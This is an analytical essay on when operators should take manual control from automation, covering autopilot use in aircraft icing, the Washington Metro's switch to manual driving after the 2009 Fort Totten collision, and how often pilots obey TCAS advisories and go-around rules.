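Another problem with the advice is that the Three Mile Island operators probably had little doubt. They believed they understood the rising water level and acted on that belief. A rule that begins "when in doubt" would not have stopped them, even if it ended with "leave it on".

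The advice barely applies to the *John S. McCain*, because the computer's assistance was already off and the helmsman did not have the steering. The crew needed a way to settle who had control. One named station would take the steering and announce it, and the others would confirm that they did not have it. Meanwhile, the crew would slow the ship on both propellers and warn nearby traffic. Slowing down is a better default for a ship than disconnecting, because it gives everyone more time to find out what is wrong.

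A default for unclear situations has to be specific to the system. Whoever writes it should compare the harm of wrongly disconnecting that system with the harm of wrongly leaving it on, and should specify which switch to use and what to do first. The trigger should be something operators can read off an instrument, because their own sense of doubt is unreliable. For some systems, this comparison will favour disconnecting early. The case for doing so is strongest where the automation hides the signs an operator needs, as an autopilot can when ice builds up on the wings.

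## Rules that require manual control in aircraft icing and on the Washington Metro

When an autopilot hides the effects of ice, the pilot lacks the signs she needs to judge when to disconnect it. US accident investigators therefore asked the FAA in 1998, and again in 2006, to make pilots of turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) fly by hand in icing. The FAA has required this only on certain aircraft. The Washington Metro took a similar approach across its whole railway after a collision in 2009, and its operators drove trains by hand for the next 15 years.

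### How an autopilot hides ice

Ice roughens a wing, which reduces lift and increases drag. An autopilot holding altitude raises the nose to restore the lift, and this adds more drag. Unless someone adds power, the aircraft slows and the autopilot raises the nose further. Eventually the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, at a higher speed than it would without ice.

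As ice builds up, a pilot flying by hand has to pull harder on the controls or keep retrimming. If the ice affects one wing more than the other, she also has to hold the wheel to one side. When the autopilot is on, it makes these corrections, so the pilot doesn't feel them. When it can no longer correct enough, it disconnects and leaves the pilot with a slow, badly trimmed aircraft that may already be stalling.

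This happened to a Cessna 208 near Moscow in November 2005. The NTSB's January *Safety Recommendation* (2006) on the Cessna 208 describes the flight recorder data. The autopilot held the aircraft at 4,920 feet while the speed fell from 118 knots to 102 and the nose rose from about level to 7.3° up. Lift varies with the square of speed, so the slowdown alone would have cut lift by about a quarter, and the wing had to meet the air at a steeper angle to make up for it. The crew were reading a checklist. The stall warning horn sounded only after the autopilot had disconnected, and all eight people on board died. The aircraft had been flying just 3 knots below its published minimum speed for icing.

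The pilots could have seen the falling speed on their instruments. But the NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have noticed the growing force on the controls and sped up.

The recorder data are better evidence than the list of similar cases. In a July 2006 letter, the NTSB counted 13 earlier icing accidents and incidents on three types of turboprop in which the autopilot was on. It did not say how many happened with the autopilot off, or how often pilots use the autopilot in ice. If they use it 90% of the time, it will be on in about 90% of icing accidents even if it doesn't affect the risk. Like other accident records, the list also leaves out flights the autopilot helped save.

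### From American Eagle 4184 to Comair 3272

The campaign for a rule began after American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. According to *Aviation Safety during Winter* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the aircraft was flying in conditions beyond those for which it was certified, and a ridge of ice built up behind its de-icing equipment.

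AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, a 2009 trade press article, reports that the NTSB responded by recommending that the FAA prohibit autopilot use in icing. The crash is not the best argument for such a rule. The ridge disturbed the air in front of an aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, and the aileron suddenly moved upward by itself. A pilot flying by hand would have felt this immediately, but might have had little warning beforehand and too little strength to correct it.

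The crash of Comair flight 3272 is a better argument. The Embraer EMB-120 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB concluded in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably formed as the aircraft descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. The pilots might not have been able to see it.

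The autopilot was working normally. As the aircraft turned left, the ice made it tend to roll further left, and the autopilot corrected for this until it suddenly disconnected. The NTSB found that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed that they needed increasing force to the right to keep the turn from steepening. It concluded that disengaging the autopilot "during all operations in icing conditions is necessary" for pilots to sense the effects of ice.

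The words "necessary" and "all" go further than the evidence from one accident supports. In their other findings, the investigators are more cautious, writing only that the pilots "might not" have perceived the problem with the autopilot on and "likely" would have noticed it while flying by hand. In their statement of probable cause, they do not mention the autopilot and blame the FAA for inadequate certification standards, de-icing procedures and minimum speeds.

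The NTSB recommended that the FAA require airline turboprop pilots to fly by hand whenever they activate their anti-ice systems. This is a useful trigger because pilots traditionally switch these systems on before entering icing conditions, so the rule would apply before any ice formed. Pilots would also know when the rule applied, since they turn the systems on themselves. A rule that applied only once pilots saw ice might never have applied to the Comair crew.

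The FAA disagreed with the recommendation. While considering it, the agency heard concerns from the airline industry, which wanted pilots to be able to use the autopilot judiciously when their workload was high. In January 2001 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action", the label it uses when the FAA has refused and further argument seems pointless.

### The Saab 340 and the exception for high workload

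On 2 January 2006, American Eagle flight 3008, a Saab 340 with 28 people on board, was climbing out of San Luis Obispo, California. The crew had the engine anti-ice on from departure because the weather was cold and damp. The first officer set the autopilot to hold a constant rate of climb. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (July 2006) gives the aircraft's speeds.

| Speed | What happened |
|---|---|
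| 165 knots | The captain sees light ice on the wipers and the left wing |
| 144 knots | The aircraft starts to roll slightly the wrong way, and the autopilot corrects it |
| 141 knots | The airline's minimum speed with ice |
| 139 knots | The manufacturer's recommended minimum speed with ice |
| 130 knots | The aircraft rolls out of control and the autopilot disconnects |

The pilots lost control about 26 seconds after the slight roll, and the stall warning came about three seconds later. The aircraft rolled 86° to the left, then 140° to the right, and lost about 5,000 feet before the pilots recovered. Nobody was hurt.

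The constant-climb setting made the problem worse. If the engines lack the power to sustain the selected rate of climb, the autopilot keeps raising the nose and the aircraft slows until it stalls. For climbing with ice on the aircraft, the airline's manual allowed only a setting that holds the speed constant and lets the rate of climb fall instead. Following that rule would have prevented much of the danger without disengaging the autopilot. But the rule applied only when there was ice on the aircraft, and the crew noticed ice only shortly before they lost control.

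If the FAA had adopted the 1998 recommendation, the crew would have been flying by hand from the start, because their anti-ice was already on. The NTSB thought the crew would then probably have noticed the falling speed and lowered the nose. It asked the FAA to require all turboprop operators to instruct their pilots to fly by hand in icing, "except during intermittent periods of high workload".

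The exception addresses the objection that had helped defeat the earlier recommendation. Flying by hand takes attention away from navigation, radio calls, checklists and the ice itself. The Saab's automatic de-icing was out of order, for example, so its crew had to operate the system by pressing three buttons in sequence, each for about six seconds. An airline pilot told AIN that a rule without exceptions could have unintended consequences, because the autopilot is meant to reduce workload.

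The threshold formula shows when the objection matters. Suppose, for illustration, that ice dangerously affects the aircraft on one icing approach in 1,000, and that in those cases 30% of crews crash with the autopilot on and 5% crash flying by hand. Flying by hand is then safer overall as long as it causes fewer than about one accident in every 4,000 approaches on which the ice is harmless. A rested crew in steady flight could surely meet that standard, but a tired crew dealing with a fault near the ground might not.

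On 27 January 2009, for example, an Empire Airlines ATR 42 was approaching Lubbock, Texas, with the autopilot on. According to the NTSB, the first officer called for flaps, but the left flaps extended only partially and the right flaps did not move. The plane crashed, so leaving the autopilot on doesn't guarantee safety either. But a rule requiring her to start flying by hand at that moment would have given her another task just as the flaps failed.

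The exception for high workload is a problem because crews are often busy at the most dangerous times. The NTSB examined 15 in-flight icing accidents and incidents involving the Cessna 208, and ten of them happened on approach or landing. The Comair crew were descending, turning and changing speed, so they could plausibly have called it a period of high workload and left the autopilot on.

The exception also leaves the rule partly to the pilot's judgment. She can see whether the anti-ice is on, but she has to judge whether her workload is high and how long an "intermittent" period may last. A tired pilot may find an ordinary approach hard work and use the exception more often. The NTSB warned against prolonged use of the autopilot in such periods, but a time limit would have been easier to follow.

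### What the FAA required and what it advised

The FAA never adopted a general rule, but it issued several narrower ones. In the table, "placard" means a printed notice fixed in the cockpit.

| When | Aircraft | FAA action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Mitsubishi MU-2 | A system that disconnects the autopilot before a stall | Required |
| From 2001 | EMB-120 | A low-speed alert, and a placard telling pilots to disengage the autopilot in icing | Required |
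| March 2006 | Cessna 208 | A placard telling pilots to disconnect the autopilot at the first sign of ice | Required for the time being |
| November 2006 | All turboprops | Disconnect at least every five minutes while ice is building up, and at once in severe icing | Advised |
| 2007 | Cessna 208 | A low-speed alert for flight in known icing | Required |

The EMB-120 placard followed another Comair flight, in March 2001. In *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents*, Thurber reports that the autopilot kept trimming the nose up as the aircraft slowed, then disconnected, and the aircraft fell from 17,000 to 10,000 feet. Investigators found that Comair's pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel it turn. This gave them back some of the feedback they lost with the autopilot engaged, but it did not prevent this upset. The nose rose by seven degrees, which would have turned the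 wheel only 1.3 times.

According to AIN, the FAA required the MU-2 to have a system that disconnects the autopilot and forces the pilot to take control before the autopilot can trim the nose up into a stall. The pilot therefore does not have to decide when to disengage. Other autopilots also disconnect by themselves in ice, but often too late. The MU-2 system still depends on a pilot who may not expect the handover, but the aircraft has not yet stalled when the pilot takes over.

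The FAA described its limit on autopilot use in the Cessna 208 as an interim measure, to last until the aircraft had an acceptable low-speed alert (*Airworthiness Directives; The Cessna Aircraft Company Models 208 and 208B Airplanes*, 2006). It then required the alert, at an estimated $8,200 per aircraft, and ended the interim rule for each operator once that operator had adopted the new manual (*Airworthiness Directives; Cessna Aircraft Company Models 208 and 208B Airplanes*, 2007).

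The FAA and the NTSB agreed that pilots were missing evidence, but the NTSB wanted them to get it by feeling the controls, while the FAA preferred to give them an instrument. An alert is inexpensive, works when the crew are busy and does not add to their workload. A commenter on the FAA's proposal objected that the airspeed indicator already gave pilots the information they needed. The FAA replied that pilots had not been diligent enough in icing, where an aircraft's performance can deteriorate quickly, and that the stall warning did not always come in time.

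The usefulness of a low-speed alert depends on the speed that triggers it. On the Saab, the wing was already losing its smooth airflow at 144 knots, above both published minimums. An alert set at the manufacturer's 139 knots would have given the crew less than 26 seconds of warning. That is still much better than a warning after the aircraft has rolled over. But the alert would not detect ice that mainly affects one wing, an imbalance a pilot can feel through the control wheel.

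The official record makes the FAA's response look more orderly than it was. According to GAO, the NTSB closed its Cessna recommendation as "acceptable action" in November 2006, when the interim rule was in force. About seven months later, the FAA's new directive took effect and began to replace that rule. The NTSB's recommendation after the Saab incident was still awaiting a response in July 2010, four years later.

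The NTSB did not always push for the autopilot ban either. AIN noted in 2009 that the board's list of most wanted safety improvements had a category for icing but did not include the ban.

### Disconnecting every few minutes

Where the autopilot is not banned in icing, pilots can disconnect it from time to time to feel whether the controls have changed. The FAA recommended this in *In-Flight Icing, Turbo Propeller Powered Airplanes* (2006) for crews whose manuals had no specific procedure, and warned them to expect unusual control forces when they disconnected.

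A regular check differs from the disengagements in the threshold formula because the pilot disconnects the autopilot to find out whether there is a problem, so she does not need to suspect one first. She can reconnect the autopilot if the aircraft handles normally. The check requires a few seconds of flying by hand, which also keeps her in practice.

Even a check every five minutes can miss a rapid loss of speed, though. According to the same FAA document, in many icing events the speed fell from cruise to a stall in less than three minutes. If the decline takes three minutes and can begin at any point between checks, a pilot who checks every five minutes has at most a 60% chance of checking before the stall, and one who checks every ten minutes has at most a 30% chance. The chance of noticing the decline is lower still, because a check at the very start may reveal nothing. Slower declines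 are easier to catch. In one Cessna 208 test flight, the aircraft lost 16 knots over eight minutes, which would leave time for at least one five-minute check.

By 2026, periodic checks had become the usual advice. The NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions?*, an alert online in May 2026, tells pilots to use the autopilot in icing "only as directed by checklists and aircraft manuals", which it says might call for disconnecting the autopilot periodically. What a pilot must do therefore depends on the aircraft. This advice is much weaker than the board's 1998 finding that pilots needed to fly by hand in all icing.

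The Cessna 208B manual requires the pilot to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes in icing. The NTSB describes a pilot near Fairbanks, Alaska, who did not do so and lost control, although he recovered and landed. It concluded that he would probably have kept control if he had followed this rule and kept to the minimum speed. But his speed had fallen below 100 knots, and the minimum was 130, so obeying the speed rule alone might have been enough.

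### Would a rule have saved Colgan Air 3407?

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The autopilot was on, there was ice on the aircraft, and the crew were probably tired. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle, and the captain had spent the previous night in the crew room at Newark airport. That year, before the investigation was finished, AIN listed the crash among recent accidents involving autopilot use in icing.

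In their 2010 final report, however, the investigators found that the ice had little effect on how the aircraft flew, and that the main problem was the crew's response to the stick shaker. The crew had reduced power and lowered the landing gear for the approach, and the aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, slowed to about 131 knots in less than half a minute while the autopilot held its altitude. The stick shaker started and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back when he should have lowered the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The investigators thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but could not determine how much it contributed.

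The answer depends on which rule the crew would have been following.

| Rule | Autopilot off as the aircraft slowed? |
|---|---|
| Fly by hand whenever the anti-ice is on (1998 recommendation) | Yes |
| Fly by hand in icing, except in brief periods of high workload (2006 recommendation) | Perhaps not, as the crew were preparing to land |
| Disconnect at least every five minutes (FAA advice) | Very unlikely |

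Only the 1998 version would clearly have had the captain flying by hand. He would then have had to pull back or trim to hold his altitude as the aircraft slowed, which might have made him look at his speed. Flying by hand would also have given him less opportunity to chat, as both pilots had been doing during the descent. This is the best argument for the rule, but it has little to do with ice, because an autopilot hides a loss of speed whether or not there is ice.

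The rule might also have made no difference. A tired pilot can trim away a growing control force without thinking about what it means. The display already showed the speed falling towards a red warning band, and neither pilot reacted. If the stick shaker had then started, the captain might have pulled back just as he did. He could still have recovered at that point because the aircraft was not yet stalling. The crew had set a switch that made the warning come at a higher speed for icing. Better training in how to respond to the warning would have addressed his error more directly than a rule about the autopilot.

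The 1998 rule would probably have improved the crew's chances, but nobody can say by how much. Saving this flight would not be enough to justify the rule. A regulator would also have to consider that some icing approaches that other tired crews complete safely with the autopilot on would go wrong if flown by hand.

### Manual driving on the Washington Metro

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing the operator and eight passengers. The moving train was under automatic control. Metro detects trains with electrical circuits in the track, and a faulty circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the system signalled that the line was clear. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but too late.

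Metro responded by switching its trains to manual driving. Operators controlled acceleration and braking and stopped the trains at the platforms. The rule was mandatory, so operators did not have to decide when to disengage the automation. Metro restored automatic driving on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the other lines in 2025.

Manual driving did not address the Metro's fault very well. Flying by hand in ice gives a pilot evidence that the autopilot had masked, but driving by hand gives a Metro operator no new evidence about a train beyond the next curve. She still follows speed limits that the system sends to her cab, and these depend on the same track circuits, so if a circuit misses a train, she can get the same false permission to proceed. She may watch the track more closely and might brake a little sooner, but correcting the fault required repairing or replacing the equipment.

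Manual driving was still a reasonable first response. Immediately after the collision, Metro did not know how many other circuits might fail, and an operator who is already driving does not have to take over when one fails. The case for manual driving weakened as engineers dealt with the circuits, but its drawbacks remained. People brake less consistently than computers, and a tired or distracted operator can overrun a platform or pass a red signal.

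Counting those two errors in both periods would be the natural way to compare manual with automatic driving. The counts would have to cover the same lines and be expressed per station stop or per signal passed, since the number of trains Metro runs varies from year to year. Without these counts, the return to automatic driving shows that Metro's managers and regulators found it acceptable, but not which mode is safer.

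Even good counts can mislead. In an invented example, trains passed 12 red signals in the last year of manual driving and 7 in the first year of automatic driving. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time. Several years of data would help, but other things change over that time, such as the trains, the track, the training and the way staff report mistakes. Wet rails can make a train overrun a platform in either mode, so a dry year would make whichever mode was in use look better.

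Metro could have made a stronger comparison by returning some lines to automatic driving well before others and comparing the changes on each over the same months. This would have controlled for the weather and any network-wide change, but not for differences between the lines.

Metro could learn little from such a comparison about the danger that led to the rule. Platform overruns are common enough to count but seldom kill anyone, while a collision like the one at Fort Totten is rare and catastrophic. Even after fifteen years without such a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one every five years, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A railway can therefore show fairly quickly that automatic trains stop more accurately, but it has to rely on tests of the track circuits to show that the trains will not collide.

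## How often crews obey mandatory rules

When the Washington Metro required manual driving, its operators could not disobey a rule to take over in an emergency, because they were already driving. Most mandatory rules require an operator to act each time a specified condition occurs, often when she is tired or in a hurry, and are supposed to spare her from deciding whether to act.

Records show that crews often don't obey mandatory rules. Pilots correctly follow roughly half of their collision-avoidance system's instructions. When company policy requires them to abandon a landing because the approach is going badly, they do so about 3% of the time.

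### Why the advisory outranks the controller

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) repeats the rule that crews must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The rule also requires them to disconnect the autopilot first, unless it can fly the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic management in Europe.

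A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows why the advisory has priority. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. The Tupolev's first officer pointed out the climb advisory, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

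Either instruction would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same source. The two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions so that one aircraft would climb while the other descended, but the controller did not know what those instructions were. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow.

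Lack of time is one reason to make the rule mandatory. Another is that each crew relies on the other to carry out its half of the plan, so even a crew with plenty of time and good judgment could cause a collision by choosing its own manoeuvre. This second reason applies only when both aircraft receive an advisory, which happened in 16% of encounters in a year of European radar data.

### What the radar recorded

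*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used those data, which cover more than nine million flight hours, to check whether pilots followed TCAS advisories. An aircraft that receives an advisory reports it to ground radar stations, so Michalski and Drozdowski could compare each instruction with how the aircraft then climbed or descended. They excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, because pilots might not have had time to respond. Of the 1,176 that remained, they could assess 1,032.

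Under the first method, an advisory counted as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By this standard, pilots followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34%.

The 34% figure is largely a product of the method. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, which is typical when TCAS instructs a crew to level off. ICAO assumes the pilot takes five seconds to react and then reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the instruction, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. The strict method can count this as flying in the opposite direction, even though the pilot has responded as ICAO expects.

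Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method that allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft has moved further away from what TCAS commanded.

| Response | Strict method, after 8 s | Strict method, after 12 s | Second method, after 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
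| None | Not separated | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% |

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, had explained the opposite responses to level-off advisories as pilots increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The second method found only one such case among 759. By then, IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations, had already repeated the 34% figure and called the trend alarming. Michalski and Drozdowski now think the strict method may overcount opposite responses, and they want to settle the matter with recordings from the aircraft.

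The second method, in turn, can overcount compliance. If a pilot is already climbing fast enough when TCAS issues a climb advisory, the method counts her as following it even if she does nothing.

### Slow pilots or unwilling ones

The improvement after 12 seconds suggests that many pilots obey but need more time. The number of advisories followed rose from 391 to 482 even though dropping the shorter ones left fewer to follow, so dropping them doesn't alone explain the improvement. But the improvement came almost entirely from one kind of advisory.

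| Followed, by the strict method | After 8 s | After 12 s | After 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level off | 43% | 63% | 64% |
| Climb or descend | 24% | 26% | 19% |

TCAS typically issues level-off advisories when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is just beyond that altitude. The crew already planned to level off there, and an engaged autopilot would do it for them. Some of the advisories counted as followed after 12 or 16 seconds may therefore be cases where the autopilot levelled the aircraft off as planned. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay responding to these advisories until they reach their assigned altitude.

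An advisory to climb or descend more often requires a change of plan. By the second method, 41 pilots had not responded to such an advisory after eight seconds and still had it after 12. Of these, 36 had still not responded, four were now moving the wrong way, and only one had begun to move the right way. If pilots were merely slow to respond, compliance should have risen clearly with time here too.

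Compliance is easiest to judge in aircraft that were flying level, because they had no climb or descent already under way that could be mistaken for a response. TCAS issued climb or descend advisories to 38 of these aircraft. After eight seconds, two were following the advisory, 11 were responding too weakly, one was moving the wrong way and 24 were not responding. The autopilot is usually holding the altitude in level flight, so the aircraft generally stays level until the pilot intervenes. Radar data cannot show whether these pilots had decided to leave the autopilot on, had not understood the advisory or were still looking for the other aircraft.

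The timing is imprecise because the radar updates only every four seconds. But this delay means pilots often had slightly more than eight seconds, so it does not excuse them.

Failing to follow an advisory can bring aircraft dangerously close together. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the five where the pilot followed a climb or descend advisory, as judged by the strict method, the aircraft passed at least 327 feet apart vertically. In the 33 where the pilot responded too weakly or in the opposite direction, the smallest vertical gap was 24 feet. There were too few encounters to measure how much these incorrect responses reduced safety.

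### Why other estimates differ

Earlier estimates of the share of advisories that pilots fail to follow range from 1% to 35%, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). The lowest estimate came from searching European reports for key words, which finds only cases that somebody reported and described in the expected terms. The highest came from 2011 data and counted every kind of deviation from an advisory, including flying at the wrong vertical speed. EUROCONTROL and IATA then surveyed pilots, and EUROCONTROL concluded that the figure was probably around 11%.

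Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that, of about 3,800 pilots who took part, 37% had received an advisory in the previous five years, and 15% of those had not followed one. The 37% figure is plausible, because Drozdowski and Michalski found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, about 41% of pilots who fly 700 hours a year should receive at least one in five years.

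Blajev and Drozdowski also report what pilots did instead of following an advisory. If the same proportions apply to the 11%, the survey can be compared directly with the radar data.

| Share of all advisories | Pilots' survey | Radar, second method |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 5% | 9% |
| Opposite response | 1% | 1% |
| Response too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive response | 1% | 4% |
| Total not followed | 11% | 45% |

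Most of the gap comes from weak responses. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet a minute when the TCAS instruction is for 1,500 probably thinks she has obeyed, and may not report the shortfall in a survey. Pilots may also forget or conceal some cases where they did nothing, but those account for much less of the gap.

Weak responses should count as compliance when measuring whether pilots try to obey, which leaves perhaps one advisory in ten unheeded. That estimate may still give too much credit to pilots who were already moving the right way. When measuring whether the rule provides the intended protection, weak responses count as failures.

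Compliance rates depend heavily on how compliance is defined. In a simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, airline pilots flew in a busy stream of traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. They complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. If all the lapses occurred in the other 32% of runs, pilots in those runs were out of compliance for an average of about a tenth of the advisory, or two seconds out of 20.

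The two studies measured different things, so their results do not show that pilots obey better in a simulator than in the air. Pritchett and Fleming also urged the pilots to use their best judgment, which is nearly the opposite of telling them to follow a mandatory rule.

### The reasons pilots give

The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye (45%). Another 15% said the advisory was too brief, 11% said they were close to the ground, and 5% said they did not trust TCAS.

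Being close to the ground can be a legitimate reason to ignore an advisory, since the rule does not require pilots to endanger the aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong one. EUROCONTROL found that it accounted for more than 70% of the advisories pilots ignored without a valid reason.

The radar data suggest that the survey does not fully explain why pilots disregard advisories. Pilots are more likely to see other traffic at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. If seeing the traffic were the main reason for noncompliance, compliance should improve at higher altitudes. Yet by the strict method, pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories after eight seconds. Perhaps some pilots who never saw the other aircraft believed the controller had the situation under control, as the Tupolev's crew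 did.

Past false alarms may also encourage pilots to wait. TCAS has no information about where the crew intend to level off, so it may issue an advisory when the aircraft would have passed safely 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who understands this can reasonably suspect that a particular level-off advisory is unnecessary. FlightGlobal reports that IFATCA wants controllers to avoid requiring a high vertical speed all the way to the assigned altitude, because this leaves pilots less freedom to slow their climb or descent and prevent such advisories.

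Training seems to help. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a programme in which pilots practised with conflicting information from TCAS and controllers. The programme increased their compliance when such conflicts arose. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 58% of pilots who had not followed an advisory precisely had been told beforehand that their training session would include one, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs precisely. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that pilots learn less from an emergency they know is coming.

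Crews also cannot follow a mandatory instruction they never receive. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, or 0.6%, with TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions to climb or descend. They believe most of these crews had chosen the wrong setting. A crew may not notice, because other aircraft still appear on the display in this mode.

### Landing from an unstable approach

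Pilots obey the mandatory rule on unstable approaches far less often. An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with its flaps, landing gear and engine power set for landing. Many airlines set this height at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is not stable at that height, the crew must *go around*, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

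About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon about 3% of those. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable. Crews would abandon about 120 of these and continue the other 3,880.

The rule requires crews to abandon an unstable approach, not to switch off automation. A crew can go around with the autopilot on or continue an unstable approach by hand, so the figure doesn't measure trust in automation or the return-to-manual decrement. The rule is still relevant because it is hard to abandon something that still seems to be working when a predefined signal requires it and little time is left. A driver whose automation is drifting slightly but has always recovered faces a similar difficulty.

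The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation that studies aviation safety, commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. Pilots recalled unstable approaches that they had either continued or abandoned. Those who had continued reported that they were less aware of how the flight was going, talked less with the other pilot and sensed less risk. They were also more tolerant of departures from the criteria for a stable approach, and many considered those criteria unrealistic.

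The foundation argues that pilots gradually lose track of the situation, underestimate the danger and come to regard breaking the rule as normal. Pilots' memories are a weak test of this explanation, because someone who has landed safely is likely to remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. But the explanation fits the very low rate of go-arounds, which a few reckless pilots could not produce.

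It proposed that pilots still check the approach at the greater heights and call out anything wrong, but leave the final decision on going around until about 300 feet. It also proposed that airlines monitor compliance, discuss the results with crews and make clear that nobody would be punished for going around.

Moving the decision to 300 feet would raise compliance partly because pilots would have fewer approaches to abandon. If half of the 4,000 unstable approaches became stable before 300 feet, pilots would have 2,000 fewer to abandon, even if no pilot behaved differently. That is a real improvement only if landing from those approaches is safe. A rule that pilots consider reasonable may also be easier to enforce, but showing this would require measuring compliance by the same criteria before and after the change.

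### What makes a rule easier to obey

Pilots must also stand down when they are unfit to fly, and the European pilot survey suggests how often they do. Differences among these three rules could explain how often pilots obey each one.

| | Resolution advisory | Unstable approach | Unfit to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A spoken command and a display | Several readings at a set height | The pilot's own sense of fatigue |
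| Time to act | About 5 seconds | About a minute before touchdown | Often hours |
| Cost of obeying | A brief change of altitude | Delay, extra fuel and a demanding manoeuvre | A missed duty and possible trouble with the airline |
| Usual result of disobeying | Nothing happens | A safe landing | A safe flight |
| How often pilots obey | About 55% (radar) | About 3% (flight records) | About 54% (pilots' own answers) |

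The percentages come from different kinds of evidence, so the similarity between the figures for advisories and fatigue means little. But pilots comply far less often with the rule to abandon a landing than with advisories, even though they have more time to do so. This counts against the idea that more time improves compliance. Extra time may even reduce compliance by giving crews the chance to talk themselves out of following the rule.

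A clear trigger does not ensure that crews obey a rule. TCAS gives pilots verbal instructions, yet nearly half of their responses are inadequate. The criteria for a stable approach are also mostly instrument readings, although a crew has to combine several of them and the approach may seem to be improving. An icing rule tied to the anti-ice switch has an equally clear trigger, but busy crews might still not obey it.

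The drawbacks of obeying probably explain more. A go-around delays everyone, uses fuel and suddenly gives the crew a lot to do. It can also be dangerous. The foundation reported that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, though the true share may be lower because crews are more likely to report a go-around that went badly. Obeying a level-off advisory usually has almost no drawbacks, because the crew were about to level off anyway. Crews comply with these advisories much better than with advisories to climb or descend, although both give the pilot the same few seconds and an equally clear command. This is better evidence than the comparison between rules because so much else is the same, even if autopilots may explain some of the difference.

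Crews need feedback on their compliance because breaking a mandatory rule usually does no harm. A short-haul pilot who takes part in 400 landings a year would see about 16 unstable approaches, nearly all of which end safely, so she comes to think the rule is stricter than it needs to be. If she flies 700 hours a year, she can expect a TCAS advisory only about once every nine years, which gives her little chance to learn from experience. The airline can provide feedback in both cases because its flight recordings show how she responded. EUROCONTROL recommends that airlines use these recordings to monitor compliance and give crews the results.

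A mandatory rule reduces the operator's decision to whether to obey. She may still check whether an exception applies, look for the other aircraft or wait to see whether the problem goes away. Practice can make her response more automatic, but reading a rule and seldom using it is unlikely to.

### Whether tired crews obey less

The radar study compares pilots by altitude, aircraft type, kind of operator and country of registration, but not by time of day or hours on duty, so it does not measure how fatigue affects compliance.

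Cargo crews, many of whom fly at night, provide only weak evidence about the effect of fatigue. By the second method, they followed 51% of advisories, compared with 59% for passenger airline crews. But cargo crews received only 35 advisories, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Cargo and passenger crews also differ in ways other than their working hours.

The experiments on sleep loss also leave it uncertain whether a tired pilot would carry out a learned response to TCAS. Sleepy students in the simulated plant carried out learned checks well, which is somewhat encouraging, but they had time to check and had practised the task shortly before. A pilot at the end of a night duty may have last practised months ago and has about five seconds to respond.

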